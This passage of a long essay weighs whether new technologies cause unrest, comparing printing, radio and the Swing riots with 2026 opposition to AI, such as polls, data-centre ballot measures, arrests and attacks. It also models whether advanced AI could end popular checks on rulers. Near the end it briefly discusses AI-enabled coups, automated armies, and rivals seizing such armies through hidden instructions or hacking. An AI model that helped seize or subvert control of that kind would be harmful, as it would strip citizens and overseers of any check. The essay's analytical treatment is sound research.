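Studies with other designs have results consistent with Rubin's. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, in *A time to print, a time to reform*, found that towns with mechanical clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and that the press helped Protestantism to spread. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied competition between printers rather than whether a city had a press. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), their data cover more than 295,000 books and pamphlets from some 200 cities. In a summary for LSE, they report that book prices, adjusted for changes in the books themselves, fell by 1.7 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg,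 which compounds to about 80 per cent over a hundred years. When one more printer opened in a city, local prices fell by another 25 per cent.

Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were already competing just before Luther's protest. Something else could have caused the competition, such as a more open-minded public, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as a natural experiment. A printer's death disrupted the local trade and often led to more competition, and its timing was unrelated to religion. They found the same relationship using these deaths. Printers with rivals had more reason to try something new than a printer with a local monopoly, who could live on safe orders from the Church.

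The effect of printing therefore depended on who controlled it, as the effect of German radio did in the 1930s.

None of these studies measures disorder. They count a city as Protestant whether its council changed the services peacefully or a crowd smashed the altars. Many cities that changed their laws also set up schools and poor relief. The German Peasants' War of 1524–1526 killed tens of thousands of people, and some rebels quoted Luther, but these comparisons of cities do not test whether print made that revolt more likely.

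### How the four channels compare

Of the possible causes of unrest, state strain has the most evidence. Financial crises shifted votes and led to street protests in many countries over a long period, and governments that ran out of money or lost wars fell in England, France, Russia and Germany. The link from new technology to state strain is weaker, because population growth, war and bad policy usually did more to cause the strain.

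The information channel ranks second for evidence on what causes unrest in general, but it has the stronger evidence on the effects of new technology itself. It has some of the best-designed studies of a technology, including those on German and American radio. However, these studies measure votes, party membership and religion far more often than violence.

Displacement ranks third. The Swing riots show that machines can cause riots, and the evidence on farm prices suggests that people in poor countries are more likely to fight when ordinary work pays badly. But hand spinners in Britain and millions of farmers after 1950 lost their work without a comparable revolt. The violence channel ranks last as an explanation of why disorder begins. Industrial weapons and transport made the First World War far deadlier, but neither dynamite nor railways explain well where political violence broke out.

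| Channel | Evidence on votes, beliefs and protest | Evidence on violence |
|---|---|---|
| State strain | Strong | Moderate, mostly from revolutions and interwar riots |
| Information | Strong | Weak |
| Displacement | Mixed | Strong in one case, weak elsewhere |
| Violence | Almost none | Strong on scale, weak on causes |

Studies should measure votes and violence separately because one does not reliably lead to the other. After the Sacheverell riots of 1710, most of the angry Tories voted the Whigs out. In Germany in 1932, many people voted for a party that was already fighting in the streets and intended to abolish elections. A study that records only a rise in the radical vote cannot distinguish between these cases.

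## Signs of disorder around AI up to 2026

By the end of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and voters in dozens of places had opposed data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. A few people had attacked AI companies or local officials. These events are too recent for economists to study as they have studied 1830 or 1933, but we can already ask how large they are and which channel they fit.

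### Public opinion and the November elections

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

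Neither party had won the public's trust on the issue. In the poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats to do a good job, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither. This is one of the more worrying results in the poll, because Huntington thought politics became unstable when no working institution took up new demands. But candidates were already responding to the demand.

On 3 November, voters in ten states went against data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns banned all data centres, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already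 organised, so the results exaggerate how united the country is against data centres. Still, in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more of them.

Data centres were also an issue in larger contests. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas the Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat. Their Senate candidate, James Talarico, had promised to end a tax exemption for data centres projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* describes a sweep by Democrats who had campaigned on reining in the industry. However, the president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives at almost every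 midterm election since the Second World War, so the Democrats would probably have gained ground even without the issue.

A vote against a data centre is also a poor measure of what someone thinks about AI. Trapnell lists the voters' worries as water, electricity, noise and land. People might raise the same objections to a large factory.

### Local campaigns, arrests and strikes

By the end of 2025 hundreds of local groups in 42 states were opposing data centres, according to a research firm cited by The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counts 833 groups in 49 states a few months later. They blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, though some of the delayed projects may still go ahead. In June Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash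 that's uniting America*, celebrated the passage of a statewide moratorium in New York.

The Soufan Center sees this growth as something like contagion. People who lived near working data centres posted accounts of polluted water, noise and higher electricity bills, and communities elsewhere began to organise before anyone had built one there. This is clearly an example of the information channel, but it operated through ordinary social media. The movement has also spread abroad. Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026.

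Police had arrested at least 37 people at American data centre protests by early August 2026 (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). Most had acted peacefully and broken only minor rules. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes further arrests at public meetings and threats against local officials. The most serious confrontation was in the Netherlands, where police arrested hundreds of people after a protest against a Microsoft data centre turned violent (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*).

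The American figure is tiny compared with the number of arrests during the Swing riots. In 1830 the British government arrested about 2,000 people in a few months, when England and Wales had about 14 million people. The same share of the American population today would be almost 50,000 people. Even if the true number of arrests in 2026 was ten times the reported number, it would be less than 1 per cent of that.

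Workers have also gone on strike over AI. Hollywood's film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI, and won a rule that studios could not require them to write with it. Video game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024, mainly over digital copies of their voices and movements. Both strikes were peaceful and ended in contracts. Like most of the Swedish strikers of the 1900s, these workers wanted better terms for working with a technology and did not try to destroy it.

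### Attacks on people and property

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, is the best overview of the violence. The table takes the main incidents of November 2025 to April 2026 from this analysis and adds two later ones.

| Date | Place | What happened | Reported motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre | Surveillance and the war in Gaza |
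| January 2026 | Berlin | Sabotage cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Thirteen bullets hit a councillor's home | A note read "No Data Centers" |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, and near Bourges in France | Fires at a research building site and at electrical facilities | Links between technology and war |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | A petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Opposition to AI companies |
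| September 2026 | Montreal | About ten people smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute | Graffiti read "burn the data centers" |
| Indictment reported November 2026 | Mesa, Arizona | A bomb at a substation that serves a data centre | None given |

The attack on Altman's home received the most attention. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). They alleged that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and carried a list of AI executives. He pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If he was, the case is weaker evidence of a political movement, although the public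 argument about AI may still have influenced his choice of target.

Threats are more common than attacks and harder to interpret. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other threats turn out to be trivial. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a user who told Anthropic's chatbot in November that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking after the chatbot had annoyed him.

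Several of the incidents in the table were only partly about AI. The electrical facilities near Bourges supplied arms factories. The anarchist network that claimed the Berlin attack has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks on infrastructure, so its cause does not depend on AI. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) gives no motive for the Mesa attack, in which the suspect injured himself and did nearly $148,000 of damage.

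Lubrano believes the violence is escalating and expects sabotage to continue. He also points out that unconnected individuals and small cells carried out most of the attacks, and that nobody has a complete database of anti-technology violence. Without one, the evidence for escalation is a list of striking incidents, which has the same weakness as a history based only on revolutions. Reporters are also more likely to connect an attack with AI now that AI is in the news.

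The table lists only three American attacks, and one of them may have had nothing to do with AI. Three attacks would equal about 4 per cent of all incidents of American political violence recorded for 2025. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) classifies seven incidents, or 9 per cent of its total, as motivated by personal grievances, so the total must have been between 74 and 82.

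Lubrano reports no deaths in the attacks from November 2025 to April 2026. Before 1914, anarchists outside Russia killed about six people a year. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology that began in 1978, long before current AI. The attackers in 2026 used old weapons, such as petrol bombs, guns and homemade explosives, so these attacks are not evidence that AI has made violence easier.

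The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* summarises an argument from the journal CTC Sentinel that data centres give AI a physical location that people can target. Opponents may live far from the company that trains a model but near a data centre and the councillor who approved it. The threshers of 1830 also had a target within walking distance.

The same organisation warns that most opposition is lawful, and that treating it as extremism could convince people that peaceful protest is useless. Before 1914, harsh policing in Spain made anarchist violence worse. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) records official warnings in May and concern that the police were watching people for criticising AI.

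### Work and hiring

It is hard to tell how many office jobs AI has taken. Technology firms slowed their hiring during 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Interest rates were rising sharply, and many of these firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may have reduced hiring since then, but it is unlikely to have started the slowdown.

Researchers can estimate a loss of jobs by comparing employment with its earlier trend:

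missing jobs = jobs expected from the old trend − actual jobs

However, a small error in the trend grows every year. To use invented numbers, if there were 60 million white-collar jobs in early 2020 and the assumed growth rate was 0.3 percentage points a year too high, the error after seven years would be about 60 million × 0.003 × 7, or 1.3 million jobs. The estimate would also include jobs lost for reasons other than AI.

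People who have lost work do not seem to be behind the violence so far. None of the motives reported in the table was a lost job, whereas the threshers of 1830 attacked the machines that had replaced them. Many people still worry about job losses. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was self-driving trucks that would run day and night.

A hiring slowdown is also harder to rally against than a mass layoff. Someone whose job applications go unanswered cannot know whether AI was the reason, and has no coworkers to protest with. But a slowdown probably hurts people at the start of their careers most, and in Goldstone's theory, competition among educated people for too few good positions is a source of political stress. Fewer openings for graduates could therefore add to this stress even if they never cause a riot.

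### Political advice from chatbots

Chatbots could also shift votes by persuading the people who consult them. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 per cent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for.

The effect depends on how persuasive the chatbots are as well as on how many people use them. Wang put Father Coughlin's persuasion rate in 1936 at about 28 per cent. If chatbots matched it, all argued against the same party and reached 10 per cent of its supporters, they would cost that party

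0.28 × 0.10 ≈ 3 per cent of its supporters,

or about half of what the same calculation gives for Coughlin. Real chatbots may be more or less persuasive than he was, and rival ones would push in different directions. Even a larger shift in votes would not in itself be disorder.

### Beliefs and movements formed around AI

Most of the violent opposition to AI has come from older ideologies, although Cowen's comparison with the seventeenth century suggests that AI should also produce new sects and ideologies. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* stresses that anti-technology extremism has a long history in the United States and spans several ideologies. Lubrano finds it among anarchists, who see technology as a tool of state control, and among far-right "eco-fascists", some of whom attacked mobile phone masts. Both groups believe that the technological system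 threatens humanity or nature and that time is running out.

Their ideas can reach far more people than would ever act on them. In April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski. His Instagram account, Nature_Pilled, had more than 200,000 followers. That figure doesn't measure membership of a movement, since many people may have followed the account for pictures of forests.

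The groups that formed around AI itself are mostly small and peaceful. PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems, while "effective accelerationists" want AI to develop as fast as possible. Neither is a radical movement in the sense used here, because PauseAI wants to regulate an industry and the accelerationists are loosely connected online, with no organisation that could replace a government. The clearest attempt at a religion was Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to prepare for a godlike AI. He closed it after a few years and announced a revival in 2023.

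The Zizians, a small group that grew out of San Francisco-area circles worried about dangerous AI, are the violent exception. Its members added strict veganism and their own theories of the mind. Investigators have linked the group's associates to six deaths between 2022 and early 2025, including those of two associates. HSToday mentions the group alongside the threats to data centres, but the other four dead included a landlord and a border guard, and none worked for an AI company. Fear of AI helped bring the group together but does not explain whom its members are accused of killing.

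The radical movements of the 1650s included at most about 2 per cent of England's people, a share equivalent to almost seven million Americans today. Many millions of Americans worry about AI, but no organised movement seeking to replace the political or economic order because of it has come anywhere near that size.

### Signs to expect without lasting disorder

Most of what happened up to 2026 would be expected even if AI brought no lasting disorder. That includes the polls showing that most people were worried, the campaigns against data centres, the strikes over contracts and the midterm losses for the president's party. A few attacks by disturbed individuals or established anarchist cells would also be unsurprising.

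The movement against nuclear power is a useful precedent. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people at a single protest against a planned nuclear plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire, about 38 times the number arrested at American data centre protests in the first seven months of 2026. Opponents delayed or stopped many reactors, and the movement then declined without a revolt.

A sign is informative only if it is more likely when disorder is on the way than when it is not. In terms of odds,

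odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if disorder is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

To take invented numbers, suppose the chance of serious disorder is 10 per cent, and that most people are worried in 95 per cent of cases where disorder follows and in 80 per cent of cases where it does not. A poll showing a worried majority would then raise the chance of disorder only to about 12 per cent. Any sign that is nearly as common in calm periods as before disorder will have a similarly small effect.

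The shots at the councillor's home and the attack on Altman's home are harder to dismiss, because people who oppose a new technology rarely try to kill anyone. The two attacks came within a week of each other, which could be a coincidence, or one could have encouraged the other. In the worst weeks of 1830, each riot led to more than one other. No such spread had followed the April 2026 attacks by early December.

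## Whether advanced AI should be expected to bring similar disorder

The protests and attacks of 2026 were reactions to AI that still left most skilled work to people. Advanced AI, which could do most of that work, including research, would be a much bigger change. Disagreements about whether it would bring disorder are mostly about how fast it would spread and how the people who lost out would respond.

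### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. AI's growth hardly affects the combined research effort of people and AI at first, because AI starts from a low base. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the combined effort soon grows at close to AI's rate.

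To show what much faster progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. People still think at their normal speed, as if they had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day throughout the century. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that human decisions would struggle to keep up with fast progress, not that it would be worse than slow progress.

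Fast growth could also make war between states more likely. In one of their examples the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). A country one unit of time ahead of its rival is then larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. With steady growth the ratio would never change. Nobody knows whether real economies would follow such a curve. But Stevenson thought the arms races before 1914 were most dangerous when one side was about to overtake the other, and on this curve a country slightly behind could expect to fall much further behind.

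Slow institutions can also hold a technology back. Cowen told Patel that a drug which now takes 20 years to develop might take 10, but would still have to go through clinical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same slowness as a danger, noting that American regulators met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out. Both views may be right, but about different technologies. Institutions set the pace of drugs and power stations because these need official approval, whereas software and rumours can spread without it, before anyone has decided what to do about them. Institutions may therefore do least to slow the technologies most likely to cause disorder.

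### Slow growth and the evidence of 2026

Cowen bases his forecast of half a percentage point of extra growth a year on the parts of the economy that change slowly. He guesses that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy, and that they might take 30 years to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did.

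Forecasts that AI models would improve slowly have already failed. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity only slightly over ten years. In July 2026, in the *Conversations with Tyler* episode "Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite", he told Tyler Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected. He said he would now raise his estimate, though "not radically", because useful applications had developed slowly, but that AI agents might change this within two or three years. Cowen said he would be shocked if AI added less than half a percentage point to productivity growth.

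Slow adoption by ordinary firms would not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which starts with the use of AI in research. A laboratory can use AI to design the next model or weapon while hospitals and schools carry on much as before.

Cowen's forecast of slow growth is compatible with his warning to Patel to expect a "massive fight" once AI starts to change how people live. An extra half a point of growth a year would leave incomes only about 16 per cent higher after 30 years than they would otherwise be, but a national average can hide severe local losses. Threshing machines spread over more than forty years and still helped to cause the riots of 1830. Cowen, who compares the present to a century of extreme disorder, notes that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically only about 1.5 per cent a year. Public opposition is also one of the obstacles to AI that lead him to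 expect slow growth.

However, this does not explain why the fight would turn violent. Seventeenth-century England also had both upheaval and slow growth, but technology did little to cause the upheaval, so that period is weak evidence about AI.

Cowen made a more direct argument in 2017, quoted in Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017). He thought that the harms and volatility of industrialisation had made Marx influential, and that Marx's ideas then did great damage elsewhere. Econlib offers a competing explanation, which it traces to Schumpeter, that industrial wealth supported a class of intellectuals inclined to attack free markets. A second Econlib post (2017) objects that socialism never became revolutionary in England, which had industrialised most freely, but did in Russia, which had barely begun. This is a strong objection to the claim that hardship in factories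 leads to revolution, but a weaker one to the claim that ideas formed in one country can do damage in another decades later.

Calling AI a normal technology is therefore only partly reassuring, because normal technologies can cause a generation of hardship. For about three decades before the 1840s, British productivity and profits rose while wages did not. Economic historians call this period Engels' Pause, and the Swing riots came near the end of it.

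### Graduates without prospects

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who works with Goldstone's theory, forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, partly because universities were producing too many graduates with advanced degrees. American politics was more violent by 2020, which supports his forecast. But he made it long before current AI, so it concerns pressures that already existed.

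AI could increase those pressures quickly. Suppose 120 graduates compete for every 100 professional jobs, so 20 miss out. If AI removes 10 per cent of the jobs, 30 miss out, a 50 per cent increase.

Adrian Wooldridge, a Bloomberg columnist, expects anger from a much wider group. In a 2026 column he called AI potentially "the greatest grievance-producing machine the world has seen". He argues that economic revolutions disrupt lives, make a few people very rich and leave everyone else feeling powerless, and that AI will do this faster. He notes that many Americans waited four decades for electricity after Edison demonstrated it in 1879, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months. The comparison exaggerates how much faster AI is spreading, because electricity required a wire to every house, whereas most ChatGPT users already had a phone or a computer. The fact that people have tried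 a chatbot also doesn't mean that it has replaced any workers.

The number of losers depends on whether AI creates work as well as removing it. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans do is related to tasks that are new since the Second World War. Industrial robots created too few new tasks in the United States, and wages fell in the places that used many robots. Japanese and South Korean carmakers, by contrast, redesigned jobs around their robots. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that new tasks would help for long, because AI that can do almost any mental work could do them too.

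Educated people also have good alternatives to revolt. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* concedes that the professionals AI threatens have far more influence over politics and the media than the Luddites did. They can campaign for licensing rules, taxes or compensation. Most live in rich countries with flexible institutions, which Olson thought least at risk.

Transformer nevertheless expects AI's opponents to lose, arguing that resistance to new technology usually fails because more people gain from the technology than oppose it. British textile trades employed as many as a million people in the 1810s, but no more than a few thousand were ever active Luddites, and almost everyone gained from cheaper cloth. Similarly, more people would welcome cheaper legal advice than would be angered by the loss of junior legal jobs. A reader replied that AI differs from looms and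 printing presses because it replaces thinking, so displaced workers may have no other skilled work to move into. If most people lost their jobs, the people harmed by AI would outnumber those who gained from it.

The campaign against nuclear power is an exception to Transformer's rule. A backlash can also cause disorder even if it fails. The Luddites failed, but only after the government had sent about 12,000 soldiers against them.

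### Age, wealth and the cost of welfare

Rich countries today have older populations than the countries that had revolutions in the past, and young men do most of the fighting in riots and civil wars. The median American is about 39, compared with 26 or 27 in 1930. Modern governments also have professional police and pay unemployment benefits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) suggests that the European Union may cope better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly.

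Those protections cost money, and much of it comes from taxes on wages. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of national income, roughly the American share, and that the government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of profits. Its revenue is

0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24 per cent of national income.

If AI cuts the wage share to 40 per cent, revenue falls to 21 per cent of national income just as more people need help. To make up the difference, national income would have to grow by a seventh or the government would have to raise taxes on profits. AI could produce that growth, and welfare would then be easy to afford. The danger is that wages could fall several years before the new revenue arrives. In 1930 the German government cut relief during a similar shortfall, though a slump had caused it, not machines.

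### Weapons, propaganda and rival camps

AI could also make killing easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered diseases and swarms of tiny drones among the possible new weapons. They calculate that one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They give the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 centimetre drone as 16 cubic centimetres when it is 32, but eight billion drones would still just about fit.

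Dynamite gave the anarchists of the late nineteenth century a new weapon but did not produce many more people who wanted to kill, and weapons developed with AI may not either. But an engineered disease could kill millions in a single attack, so even a handful of attackers could do more harm than they did in 1900. Stockpiles of protective equipment and early detection of new diseases would reduce this danger, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare both in advance.

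Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up the spread of ideas as well. It could produce and test many versions of a conspiracy theory or ideology and keep the ones that win the most converts, before people had learned to resist them. Control of the leading models would matter a great deal, as control of radio did in Germany, because a few companies or governments running them could push everyone in one direction. Cowen thinks freely available models will prevent this. Acemoglu put the chance that the makers of the largest models will not dominate at around 30 per cent, a figure he admitted making up, while Cowen suggested 95 per cent. But wide access would bring back the conditions of the 1640s, with many competing publishers and nobody able to restrain them.

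Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believe AI will ruin them may act before it does. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. He also thinks displaced professionals would organise better than earlier workers did.

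Workers might organise well and still have little power. Swedish strikers could leave their employers' new machines idle, whereas a company that had replaced its staff with AI could keep operating through a strike. Jedlička's two camps are hard to find so far. Worry about AI cuts across American political parties, and many people who use chatbots at work may also oppose a data centre near their home. His theory, which he acknowledges is not a complete predictive model, allows for revolt, regulation that stops AI and peaceful compromise, so almost any outcome would fit it.

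### Why elites gave people the vote

All these arguments assume that ordinary people could still threaten their rulers. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this threat helped create modern democracy. In their account, nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution, and the new voters then made them pay for schools and welfare. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The theory also fits the events of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands (Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*).

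The puzzle is why the rich did not simply hand over some money and keep their power. Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is that nobody would have trusted them to go on paying. In their model a poor person earns p, average income is m, and the poor make up a share λ of the population. The highest workable tax would give each poor person an extra g a year. The poor are able to revolt only in a fraction q of years, and a revolt leaves them a fraction μ of the economy to share. They value next year's income at a fraction β of this year's. In simplified notation, their options in a year when they could revolt are worth the following amounts per year:

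- revolution: μm ÷ λ
- the vote: p + g
- transfers from rulers who keep power: p + g − β(1 − q)g

The last term is what the poor expect to lose in quiet years, when the rich have nothing to fear and stop paying.

In an example with invented numbers, average income is 100, the poor are 80 per cent of the population and earn 50 each, transfers add 20, a revolt leaves half the economy, and β is 0.9. Revolution is worth 62.5 to each poor person and the vote is worth 70. If the poor can threaten revolt one year in five, transfers without the vote are worth only 55.6, less than revolution, so the rich have to grant the vote to prevent one. Transfers are worth 64.6 if the poor can threaten revolt seven years in ten, which is enough for the rich to keep power. A well-organised working class may therefore get welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with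 its large socialist party, built a welfare state so early.

They consider rival explanations, including changing moral values, competition between parties for new voters and pressure from the middle class, and accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women. The British Reform Act of 1832 fits their model only partly, because it gave the vote to a small minority, and a partial reform like that achieves nothing in the model.

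### How AI could end the threat

Advanced AI would have two opposite effects in the model. If it took most people's jobs, p might fall from 50 to 10 while average income stayed at 100. At the same tax rate, the vote would then be worth 46, much less than a revolution, so even full democracy would not prevent one unless taxes on the rich rose by about half. But if automated police and soldiers could defeat any revolt, μ would in effect be zero, so the poor would not revolt however little they earned, and the rich could stop paying taxes to support them.

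The order of these changes would therefore matter. If AI replaced a country's office workers long before its soldiers, the country would go through a dangerous period in which more people wanted to revolt and a revolt had a real chance of succeeding. There might be no revolt at all if AI replaced the soldiers first.

James II and Nicholas II both fell after their own soldiers stopped obeying them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check. A government that no longer needed people as soldiers, officials or taxpayers would have less reason to listen to them, and AI surveillance might let it prevent protests. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, but AI could remove that need. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that leaders could take full control through an automated army, which is also the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson and colleagues.

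Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends little on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly states that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend much of their oil money on public jobs and services, so rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may still pay to keep them content. They might stop if they no longer had any reason to fear their citizens. *Position* therefore argues that governments should pass its tax while they still need their citizens.

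Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as passive and ignore the conflict that would break out during the transition. This criticism is fair for the transition itself, because replacing an army would take years and people would notice, but it is less convincing for the period afterwards. A stronger objection is that rulers might not be able to control their machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rivals could seize an automated army through hidden instructions or hacking, so a country without revolutions could still have sudden coups.

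Calm would then be hard to interpret. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) describes three kinds of government. A tough one can crush a revolt without loss to itself and concedes nothing. A flexible one would lose a lot by repressing, so it makes a limited concession. A weak one cannot repress at all and has to accept democracy. If people know which kind they face, no revolt happens under any of them. A revolt can happen when they are unsure, because a small concession can look like weakness. The paper's example is Louis XVI's decision to call the Estates General. People might be similarly unsure about a government whose new AI police had never faced a real crowd.

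### What to watch over the next few years

The table sets out what each view would lead us to expect by about 2030.

| | Fast change brings disorder | AI spreads like earlier technologies | Automated force keeps people quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a new ability to wide use at work | Months | Years | Short, at least in policing |
| Graduate unemployment | Rises and stays high | Rises a little, then falls as new jobs appear | May stay high |
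| Political violence | More deaths, with attacks setting off others | Rare, isolated attacks | Falls even though grievances remain |
| Government help for the losers | Too late or too small | Grows with the need for it | Shrinks without much protest |
| Police and soldiers | Mostly people, who sometimes refuse orders | Mostly people | Mostly machines |

The first two rows resemble a test in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025). AI fits the pattern of earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, but not if it overwhelms them within months. The test needs numbers to be useful. For example, researchers could decide now that graduate unemployment three percentage points above its 2019 level for two years running would count against the optimists.

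Opinion polls will help less if repression explains the lack of protest, because people who fear the police hide their views. Taxes and benefits are harder to fake than poll answers. The rich pay to keep the peace under Acemoglu and Robinson's flexible and weak governments, but pay nothing under a tough one. If protests disappeared while wages, benefits and taxes on profits all fell, the most likely reason would be that people no longer thought they could win.
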